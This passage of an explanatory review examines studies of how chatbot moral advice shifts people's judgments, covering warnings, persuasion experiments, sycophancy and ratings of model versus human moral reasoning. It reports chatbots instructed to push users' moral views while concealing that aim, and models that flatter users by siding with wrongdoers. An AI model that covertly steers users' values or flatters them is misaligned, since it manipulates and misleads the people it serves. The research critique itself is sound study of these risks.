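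Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the plain partisan warning and by 0.86 after the version with a photograph, so the warnings weakened the model's effect by 23% and 28%. An even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased weakened it significantly less than either. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have examined the model's case rather than ignored it.

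Unlike the warnings that failed, this one gave people a direction to correct in. But most of the persuasion survived, and what the warning prevented was persuasion towards the view that experts consider correct. It made people more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. A similar warning about moral advice might tell readers that a model leans utilitarian. That could put opponents of utilitarianism on their guard, but it would not help with a model that recommends the push under one wording and forbids it under another, because that model has no consistent lean to correct for.

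In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants could check the advice. They judged whether images of tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, always the ones with one particular mix of cells. The table shows the share of these ten samples that participants misclassified while the AI was advising them.

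| Experiment and warning | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 2: AI systems can be biased and make errors | About 17% | About 30% |
| 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

The warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments but had no clear benefit in the third while the AI was on. People who worked without the AI there got only 4% of these samples wrong, so even the warned group did far worse than it would have without the AI. When the AI was switched off, the warned group made fewer of the AI's characteristic errors than the unwarned group (15% vs. 24%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

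Knowing how unreliable the AI was did not protect people either. In the first experiment, the group that received no accuracy figures guessed the AI's error rate best (22%, when the true rate was 17%) and followed its errors most. In the same experiment, telling people that 80% of the recommendations were correct had no significant effect, although this means the same as saying that 20% are wrong.

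When these warnings worked, it was presumably because they prompted people to look at the sample again and check which cells were in the majority. The bridge dilemma has nothing comparable to check, so a reader who takes a warning seriously can only think again, already knowing the chatbot's verdict.

### Writing the answer down first

Krügel and colleagues hope digital literacy will help, and suggest that users ask the chatbot for opposing arguments, but they didn't test this. The Japanese experiment by Tamura and colleagues is a reason for some caution, since about a third of participants reversed their judgment after ChatGPT argued against it. Asking for the opposing case may help users understand the problem better, or it may just lead them to adopt the last opinion they read.

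Naaman's simpler habit is to write down his own thoughts before he turns to an AI. This wouldn't necessarily make anyone harder to persuade. Wolff's participants in Germany committed to a decision before they saw any advice, and many still changed it when the advice disagreed. But someone who has written down "I would not push him" doesn't have to guess afterwards what she would have said without the chatbot.

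## What changes when the advice comes in a conversation?

Participants in the trolley experiments read a single text and could not reply to it. In a real chat, people can object, ask for reasons and reveal what they already think, and the chatbot can adapt its replies. Two papers from 2026 report that a chatbot instructed to push people in one direction shifted their moral judgments, and that the shift was still present about two weeks later. Only one of the papers rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions and tend to agree with the user, which could leave people's judgments unchanged but make people more confident in them.

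### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rate eight everyday wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. The chatbot discussed the act in four of the eight rounds and, as a control, chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

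The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for example by mentioning pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness by mentioning foreseeable harm or the duties of a role. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It argued mostly by asking questions, and the researchers instructed it never to reveal its aim.

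| Average rating | First | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 participants whom the chatbot pushed in both directions. Among all 47 participants, the ratings it pushed towards leniency fell slightly further, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

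Teng and colleagues write that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not significant in either direction. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was small after the chat and had disappeared by the follow-up.

Participants rated the persuading and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is Teng and colleagues' only evidence that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them, and it is weak because the persuading chatbot discussed right and wrong while the neutral one discussed pets.

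### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle by themselves. A rating reflects a settled view plus whatever happens to influence the person at that moment. When someone gives a 3, the momentary part was probably low, and it is unlikely to be as low next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If m is the average rating and r is the correlation between first and later ratings, an act first rated x should later get, on average,

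m + r(x − m)

With m = 6.4 and r = 0.54, this formula turns 3.19 into 4.67 and 7.49 into 6.99. The actual two-week averages were 4.67 and 6.97. These values of m and r are plausible, since the 47 participants' average first rating was 6.06 and single ratings given two weeks apart often correlate only moderately. Regression alone could therefore, in principle, produce both lasting shifts.

The flat averages after neutral chats don't rule this out. They pool acts that people first rated high with acts they first rated low, so falls and rises cancel out. The paper's overall persuasion score has the same weakness. Any movement towards the middle counts as success for the acts the chatbot discussed, but movements in opposite directions cancel out for the controls.

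In their supplement, Teng and colleagues make a fairer comparison by splitting the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. The results support the immediate effect. Ratings changed over the five minutes only when the chatbot had discussed the act, and the difference from the matching controls was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008).

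The two-week result is much less clear. Control acts first rated above 5 also fell between the second and third ratings (p = 0.005), although nobody had argued about them, while the ratings pushed towards leniency held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. But it also means that the controls were catching up, as in this invented example:

| Average rating | First | After the chat | Two weeks later |
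|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chat, first rated above 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

Here the persuaded ratings hold nearly steady while the control ratings fall, yet after two weeks the persuasion has made no difference. Teng and colleagues do not report the test that matters, which would compare the change from first to last rating between the two rows. The push towards strictness had an immediate effect three times as large, so more of it may have lasted. But judging from the degrees of freedom, the follow-up comparison with matched controls includes only about 19 people.

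Thinking about a moral wrong for five minutes might also make an extreme rating more moderate, whichever way the chatbot argues, and using a chat about pets as the control doesn't rule that out. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot argues, regardless of the participant's first rating, would address both problems.

### Opposite pushes, assigned at random

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, assigned the direction of the advice at random. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist and another as a utilitarian. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the two versions, and judged them alone again after two more weeks. The conversations were short, about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

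These dilemmas are much closer to the trolley cases. In ten of them, a harmful act brings about a better outcome overall, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify it, and both theories reject it. Comparing the two sets separates motives that a single verdict mixes up, since someone who refuses to push may care about the rule against killing or may just care little about how many people die. The method gives each person a utilitarian score U and a deontological score R:

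U = P(reject harm | theories agree) − P(reject harm | theories conflict)

R = P(reject harm | theories conflict) / (1 − U)

If a person rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where the theories agree and in five of the ten where they conflict, then U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and R = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The paper reports these scores on a standardised scale.

| Score and chatbot | Before | After the chats | Two weeks later |
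|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, deontological chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The groups started out alike and then moved apart, which regression to the mean can't explain. Lyu and colleagues describe the later decay as slight. That is fair for the utilitarian score, where the gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth, but the gap in the deontological score shrank by about two-fifths. The study is still the best evidence that a conversation can affect moral judgments weeks later. It doesn't establish that people adopted a new moral outlook, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas and some participants may have remembered their earlier answers. Also, a fifth of the 160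 people recruited didn't complete all three sessions.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with this group, and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. The utilitarian result is surprising because brief utilitarian advice had little effect in Wolff's German experiments. Conversation may explain the difference, because a chatbot can respond when someone says that the act is simply murder. But Lyu's participants also heard one theory defended 20 times, and no group read the same arguments as fixed text.

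Lyu and colleagues also asked these participants about 11 proposed policies, from compulsory organ donation to restrictions on gun ownership. They estimate that the deontological chatbot made people less willing to vote for each one by raising their deontological scores, and that the utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. These indirect effects come from a statistical model that relies on the assumption that the change in scores caused the change in policy views, so they are weaker evidence than the differences between the groups.

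### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot in ordinary use isn't instructed to defend one moral theory, but it does tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one case from the study, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

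The paper also describes three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the wrongdoer in a conflict and read one reply, which either took their side or criticised them. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that did one or the other. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes.

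| Agreeing minus critical chatbot, on seven-point scales | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, one reply, first experiment | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, one reply, second experiment | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat had the smallest effect, so there is no sign here that conversation strengthens advice. This doesn't show that conversation weakens it, because participants in the live chat discussed their own conflicts, which people know better than imagined ones. These participants trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which followed people over weeks of discussing personal dilemmas, reports that most chose a sycophantic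 AI over more balanced ones when given the choice, because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. They did not become more intellectually humble.

All three experiments compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI. They also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. As with an advice effect measured without a baseline, we therefore can't tell whether the agreeing chatbot made people self-righteous or the critical one made them think again.

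*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that much of a chatbot's influence in conversation may come from criticism. In conversations about everyday topics, a chatbot designed to be objective lowered agreement with the statement under discussion by 0.36 points more than an ordinary chatbot did. People also trusted the objective chatbot less. On most measures, they rated the ordinary chatbot much like two deliberately sycophantic ones.

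### When agreement brings people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) includes the missing comparison group. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to share with someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

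Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the chatbot than without it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because people in the no-chat group had also stated a leaning first. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the effect weakened, but people still didn't end up further apart than they would have without a chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

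This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user has overlooked. The effect was about as large in moral tasks as in others, but the moral tasks were mostly economic decisions, in which a person can give a little more or less. In the bridge dilemma, people must answer yes or no, and most can see both sides without help. A chatbot that agrees with them may therefore offer less new information and be more likely to simply confirm their first judgment.

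### A chatbot that agrees about the bridge

A fixed verdict can change the share of readers who approve of the push, because some readers will disagree with it and may be persuaded. Suppose 40 of 100 people approve of the push before any advice, and half of those who disagree with a verdict adopt it. A verdict in favor of the push would raise approval to 70, and a verdict against it would lower approval to 20. A chatbot that agreed with each person would leave approval at 40.

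| Invented advice | Approve before | Approve after |
|---|---|---|
| Always for the push | 40 | 70 |
| Always against the push | 40 | 20 |
| Agrees with each person | 40 | 40 |

The advice effect for the fixed verdicts is 50 points. In the last row, everyone who received advice for the push approves of it and everyone who received advice against it disapproves. Comparing those two groups would give an effect of 100 points, although nobody changed their mind. The formula for D works only when the verdict is independent of what the reader already thinks. With a chatbot that agrees with its users, researchers would have to look for changes in confidence, because someone who was barely willing to push might leave the conversation certain that pushing is right.

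Current models probably wouldn't agree with everyone about the bridge. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were more agreeable or more non-committal when replying to a user than when evaluating the same material independently. But *Beyond Sycophancy*, whose dilemmas include trolley problems, found that models given an argument for another position closed 30–50% of the gap if that position was at most two points away on a seven-point scale, and only 7–24% if it was four or more points away. A user who leans slightly towards pushing might persuade a hesitant model, while one who is sure of it might meet resistance.

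The experiment by Tamura and colleagues comes closest to testing this on people, but ChatGPT always contradicted the participants, who could not argue back, and the researchers did not ask them again later. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot that agrees with people makes them surer of a verdict on the switch or the bridge. None compared a live conversation about either case with a fixed text making the same arguments, or checked a trolley verdict again after a few weeks. Lyu and colleagues came closest to such a follow-up, but they pooled scores across 20 dilemmas, so their results don't show how long a changed verdict on any one of them lasts.

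## Do people rate a model's moral reasoning above a human's?

When people don't know who wrote some moral reasoning, they usually rate a language model's text about as highly as a human's, and often a little higher. But when asked whom they would rather consult about a moral problem, most choose a human. Both findings come mainly from studies of everyday wrongs and personal problems. The few studies that used sacrificial dilemmas are harder to interpret, because readers tend to approve of whoever agrees with their own verdict.

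### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared moral judgments by GPT-4 with those of students in an introductory philosophy course. The students and the model each explained in a few sentences why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, broke moral rules. The other five, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, broke only social conventions.

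The raters resembled the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. The abstract gives the 299 who completed the survey, but the analysis covers only the 286 who also passed the attention and comprehension checks. The raters read the two answers to each question side by side and compared them on ten qualities, with the option of stating no preference. They were not told that a machine had written one of the answers.

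For each quality, the table shows how many more of the ten pairs the average participant awarded to GPT-4 than to the student. The last column converts this difference into GPT-4's share of choices, assuming participants always picked one of the two. If some stated no preference, GPT-4's share of the remaining choices was higher than shown for the qualities on which it led.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of ten pairs | Equivalent share of choices |
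|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 65% |
| More rational | 2.40 | 62% |
| Agree with it more | 2.10 | 61% |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 58% |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 56% |
| Fairer | 1.12 | 56% |
| Better person | 1.08 | 55% |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | 50% |

The first seven differences are statistically significant. Participants saw no clear difference in compassion, or in how emotional or biased the answers were. GPT-4's lead in rated intelligence and rationality was more than twice its lead in rated virtue.

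Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for overall quality (r = 0.64). This statistic mostly reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4, and the typical preference was modest, with a median lead of 1.4 pairs out of ten. That lead was enough for GPT-4 to pass a test that Allen and colleagues had proposed, which a machine passes if judges rate its moral discourse at least as highly as a human's.

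The selection of answers favoured the students. Two raters had picked the best of 68 students' answers, partly by how much they agreed with them, whereas the researchers used GPT-4's first answer. But GPT-4's answers were a quarter longer on average (405 characters to 324), even though the researchers had told it to be brief.

After the ratings, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Participants chose correctly about 71% of the time. Accuracy was lowest (58%) for the case of someone setting a fire and highest (82%) for the case of someone trying on a shirt in a store. Before they were told, only seven people had guessed that a machine was involved.

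Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped people identify them. Their results offer some evidence against this. People preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly when the act was a moral wrong, but they were slightly better at identifying them when it was a breach of convention. If quality had been the main clue, they should have been better at identifying the answers about moral wrongs. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues, each named by 70%.

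### Against a professional ethicist

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared a model with a more demanding standard than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral problems in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In a separate comparison, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly higher than those of ordinary Americans.

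Scientific American quotes the researchers' claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". A later paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), says the finding is about *perceived* moral expertise. This description is safer because the raters were members of the public recruited online, and no one had established which advice was right.

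Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared a model with Appiah but included raters with more experience of ethics. They recruited 100 members of an online panel, 69 MBA students at the Wharton business school, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and one rabbi). They took 20 dilemmas from columns published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. GPT-4o could have learned his answers to the dilemmas that Dillion and colleagues used, because the dates of those columns overlap with its training data. Meincke and colleagues also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style.

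Some raters scored single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale, without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4's answers averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that raters favor Appiah's answers by more than about a quarter of a point on average. Other raters read both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time, a barely statistically significant majority (p = 0.035).

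This preference came mostly from the online panel, whose members chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time and the MBA students 51.3%, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Only 11 experts made these choices, so experts in general might prefer GPT-4's advice anywhere from a third to three-quarters of the time. The study is reasonable evidence that laypeople find GPT-4's advice as useful as a professional's, but weak evidence about what experts think.

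### When people know the source

In their second study, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people at random into three groups and gave each person five of the same 20 dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whose advice they would rather receive | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with sources named | Which advice was more useful | 53.2% | 46.8% |
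| Both answers, with sources hidden | Which advice was more useful | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues treat the "chose the human" column as a measure of algorithm aversion, which is lower among people who saw the advice and lower still among those who didn't know its source. But the first group answered a different question from the others. A person can find a chatbot's advice more useful and still want to hear from a human, perhaps because a human can be held responsible or can sympathise. As Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% therefore reflects both reading the advice and answering a different question.

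The 72.6% isn't clearly algorithm aversion either, because these participants had read no advice and many may have expected a human expert's advice to be better. The 46.3% means only that Appiah's text won slightly fewer than half of the comparisons. It can't reflect aversion, because those participants didn't know the source.

The second and third groups read the same texts and answered the same question, so comparing them isolates the effect of naming the sources. Naming them lowered the AI's share by 6.9 percentage points (p = 0.005). This small aversion was enough to change which of the two advisors had the larger share.

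Landes and colleagues found no such effect in their first experiment on everyday dilemmas. They attributed the same advice to either ChatGPT or a philosopher named Frederick Shields, and participants rated its quality almost identically. Participants did rate Shields as a somewhat more reliable advisor (58 to 51 on a 100-point scale). The two studies' results may differ because Meincke's participants saw the human and the machine side by side, which invites comparison, while each of Landes's participants saw only one label.

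In four of the 20 dilemmas in Meincke's study, people who read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who knew only the dilemma. These four dilemmas, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the rest. Appiah had also said clearly what to do in them, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Four dilemmas are too few to separate the effects of these two differences, but readers may have marked GPT-4 down for not answering the question.

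### Machine justifications in sacrificial dilemmas

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used 60 scenarios. Some had no moral stakes, and the rest were either "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as the switch, or "personal" ones, such as the bridge. Thirty people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, answered yes or no to each scenario and gave a reason. About 77 new participants per model then read these answers, guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason.

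Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for davinci-002 and 71% of the time for davinci-003. They agreed more with the human answers when nothing moral was at stake, and there was no clear difference in impersonal dilemmas. In personal dilemmas they agreed more with the machine's answers, although the difference was significant only for davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the machine's judgments in these hard cases as better reasoned.

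The verdicts could explain this result without any help from the reasoning. Garcia and colleagues' measure of agreement averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reason. They also report that davinci-003 endorsed the harmful act in personal dilemmas less often than the human writers did. Readers who oppose pushing people off bridges would then agree with davinci-003 more often, whatever they thought of its reasons. Suppose that 70% of readers oppose the sacrifice in such a case:

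| Source (invented numbers) | Answers opposing the sacrifice | Average agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 60% | 54% |
| Model | 95% | 68% |

The model is 14 points ahead in this example only because it gives the popular answer more often. To tell whether people prefer its reasoning, researchers would have to compare human and model texts that reach the same verdict.

Participants also agreed less with texts they believed came from a machine, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But participants formed these beliefs from the same texts they were judging, so their disagreement may have led to the belief. Someone who dislikes a cold argument for smothering a baby may conclude that only a computer could have written it. Meincke's study avoided this problem by assigning labels at random, and the bias there was small.

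The same difficulty affects the finding that people disliked cost-benefit language. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement with a text, while "murder" predicted agreement. But cost-benefit words are common in answers to personal dilemmas, where most people reject the sacrifice anyway. Participants may have objected to the recommendation or the whole scenario rather than the wording. In one set of texts, cost-benefit words also led readers to suspect that a machine was the author, which would link suspicion with disagreement even if neither caused the other.

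For that set, Garcia and colleagues had another model shorten davinci-002's answers and add typing errors. People then found it harder to tell which answers came from a machine, but they still agreed less with those they thought did.

### Trust in advisors who favour the sacrifice

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, kept the advice identical and assigned its source at random. Their first study, with 1,008 people in Britain, used four sacrificial dilemmas. In two, the victim's death is the means of saving the others, as on the bridge. An example is whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't discover the people hiding with it. In the other two, the death is a side effect, as with the switch. An example is whether to redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one person.

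Participants first gave their own judgment, then read a recommendation from either a human expert or an artificial moral advisor. Each recommendation came with a one-sentence justification that appealed either to the greater good or to the duty not to kill. Participants then rated the advisor. They trusted the artificial advisor less than the human, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame people more for following its advice.

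Participants also trusted advisors less for recommending the sacrifice when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect. This partly reflects their own views, because 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and only 42% in the others. When Myers and Everett adjusted for how far each person agreed with the advice, people trusted the utilitarian advisors, who recommended the sacrifice, less in both kinds of dilemma. They distrusted both human and machine advisors for this, and the effect was not clearly stronger for machines (p = 0.059 for the difference).

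Myers and Everett conclude from four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, that people expect an AI to be utilitarian. If so, a chatbot that advises against the sacrifice may surprise its readers. In the first study, people who agreed with an AI advisor were less inclined to expect to agree with it again than people who agreed with a human advisor. The first group seems to have regarded the AI's good advice as something of a fluke, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.031).

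Tone may also matter. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which a warm chatbot earned more trust when little was at stake. In grave cases, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more. This is compatible with Myers and Everett's findings, since people can regard an advisor as a capable moral agent without trusting it. It also suggests that the penalty for utilitarian advice depends on how the advisor presents it, and a single sentence about the greater good leaves little room for presentation.

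In both of the main studies that used sacrificial dilemmas, readers' own verdicts affected how they judged the advice or the advisor. In Myers and Everett's data, agreement with the advice was a much stronger predictor of trust than whether the advisor was human. This is probably also true of the other quality ratings.

### What do the ratings measure?

One possible explanation is that people prefer GPT-4's more fluent style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, takes this view. GPT-4's answer about the robbery refers to "the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy", while the student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent man. The two objections are much the same, but a reader could easily prefer the first because it sounds more educated. This would fit the ratings, which put GPT-4 well ahead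 on intelligence but not on compassion.

People also seem to like model prose when there is no moral problem to solve. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked speakers of 14 languages to choose the better moral for a story, and over more than 2,100 choices they consistently preferred morals written by models to those written by humans. In *MORABLES* (2025), readers compared several correct model-written morals for fables and favoured the more detailed and discursive ones. Such a preference would give a model an advantage over a terse human in any side-by-side comparison, whatever the quality of its moral reasoning.

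Some evidence suggests that style doesn't fully explain these ratings. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, neither the length of a text nor its typing errors predicted whether people agreed with it, although both affected whether they thought a human had written it. Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style from one sample reply, and it still did at least as well as he did. But agreeing with a text is different from rating its quality, and imitating one reply doesn't remove every difference in style. Meincke and colleagues also note that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

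A better test would separate style from content. Researchers could have a model rewrite the human answers in its own style without changing their reasons or verdicts, and have a skilled human writer do the same for the model's answers. If the ratings followed the style, fluency would explain them. Garcia took a step in this direction but rewrote only the machine's texts.

The result also depends on which humans the model is compared with. GPT-4 was rated clearly above undergraduates writing a few sentences for a survey, and roughly level with a professional philosopher writing for a newspaper. But expertise may matter less than this suggests. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) scored answers to new moral vignettes on five aspects of moral reasoning, such as picking out the morally relevant features and reaching a clear conclusion. Professional philosophers did about as well as other people.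 GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from the non-philosophers in picking out the relevant features. Either training in philosophy adds little on such tasks or the scores don't capture what it adds. If the scores don't capture it, matching a philosopher's score would not show that a model reasons like a philosopher.

The strongest influence on a rating may be whether the reader likes the conclusion. Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o write two four-sentence pieces of advice for each everyday dilemma, one for the selfish option and one for the generous one. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. On average, people rated the quality of the generous advice 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39. This 40-point gap is far larger than any difference between human and machine in these studies, although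 it may be harder to write a good argument for breaking a promise to an uncle.

Aharoni and colleagues included agreement among the ten qualities they averaged into their overall score. Most readers would presumably condemn an armed robbery, so a clear statement of why it is wrong can please nearly everyone. No verdict on the bridge dilemma can, because people disagree about it. A model's lead over humans on everyday wrongs might therefore shrink on a sacrificial dilemma, or vary a great deal from reader to reader, since half the audience may dislike the answer before considering the reasons.

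Readers may still have been responding to real moral insight. GPT-4's answers may have included considerations that the students missed, which would be a good reason to rate those answers higher. But a high rating can't show that a verdict is correct. The students in Ikeda's study rated arguments for and against the same sacrifice as about equally persuasive, though at most one of the two verdicts can be right.

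People can praise a model's moral explanations even when its judgments differ from theirs. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated, but they differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. These differences don't show that the models were wrong.

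### High ratings and changed verdicts

No study has connected these results to the trolley experiments by showing that people follow chatbots because they admire their reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues asked people to compare texts about acts such as robbery but did not test whether the texts changed anyone's view. Meincke's participants judged which advice would be more useful to the person who had written to the newspaper. Myers and Everett recorded people's judgments before the advice but not after, and their question about willingness to rely on the advisor concerned other, unspecified issues.

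In studies that measured both, people's ratings of a chatbot's moral advice have often not matched its influence on them. Krügel and colleagues found that people granted ChatGPT less moral authority than a moral advisor even when they had followed ChatGPT's advice. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, one version of a chatbot first gave bad advice, such as telling a person whose teammates weren't pulling their weight to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for a helpful version's, but the bad advice did not make the chatbot less persuasive later.

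The results for selfish advice also show no sign that higher-rated advice has more influence. People in the first experiment rated the selfish advice about half as highly as the generous advice, but in the second experiment judgments moved further after selfish advice (22 points on a 100-point scale) than after generous advice (15 points). This analysis was exploratory and counted movement in either direction. People who began near the generous end of the scale also had more room to move towards the selfish end.

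One reason may be that people rate advice by how well it matches their own view, but advice can only change a view that differs from it. A reader who already thinks you should keep your promise to your uncle will give high marks to advice that says so, and won't change their mind. Someone who disagrees may rate the advice poorly and still move a little towards it. Across a group, the best-rated advice could therefore change the fewest judgments.

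To find out whether good reasoning makes people adopt a verdict on the bridge dilemma, researchers would have to vary the quality of the argument while keeping the verdict the same. They could give some people a strong case for pushing and others a weak one, do the same with cases against pushing, and compare the advice effect D for strong and weak arguments. A separate group could provide the blind ratings, so that nobody would rate a text after following its advice. In the closest experiment so far, the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues, D did not fall when they removed ChatGPT's argument.

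## How confidently should a model answer a sacrificial dilemma?

A model can reasonably sound more confident that it's wrong for a judge to frame an innocent man than that it's wrong to push a stranger off a bridge. It is harder to say how confident it should sound about the bridge, partly because confidence in a moral answer can mean three things: the probability that the verdict is right, the share of people or ethical theories that support it, or how often the model would give the same verdict if the user reworded the question. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models rated their confidence about the switch at 5 out of 5, but the rating didn't show which of these it measured.

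### Probability, support and stability

An answer can score high on one of these measures and low on another, as three invented cases show.

| Invented answer | Probability of being right | Support | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't push the stranger", from a model that says so in 98 of 100 wordings | Disputed | Roughly half of people | 98% |
| "Don't frame the innocent man", from a model that says so in 60 of 100 wordings | High | Nearly everyone | 60% |
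| "Slavery is acceptable", from a model trained only on slaveholders' writings | Close to zero | Nearly everyone the model learned from | 98% |

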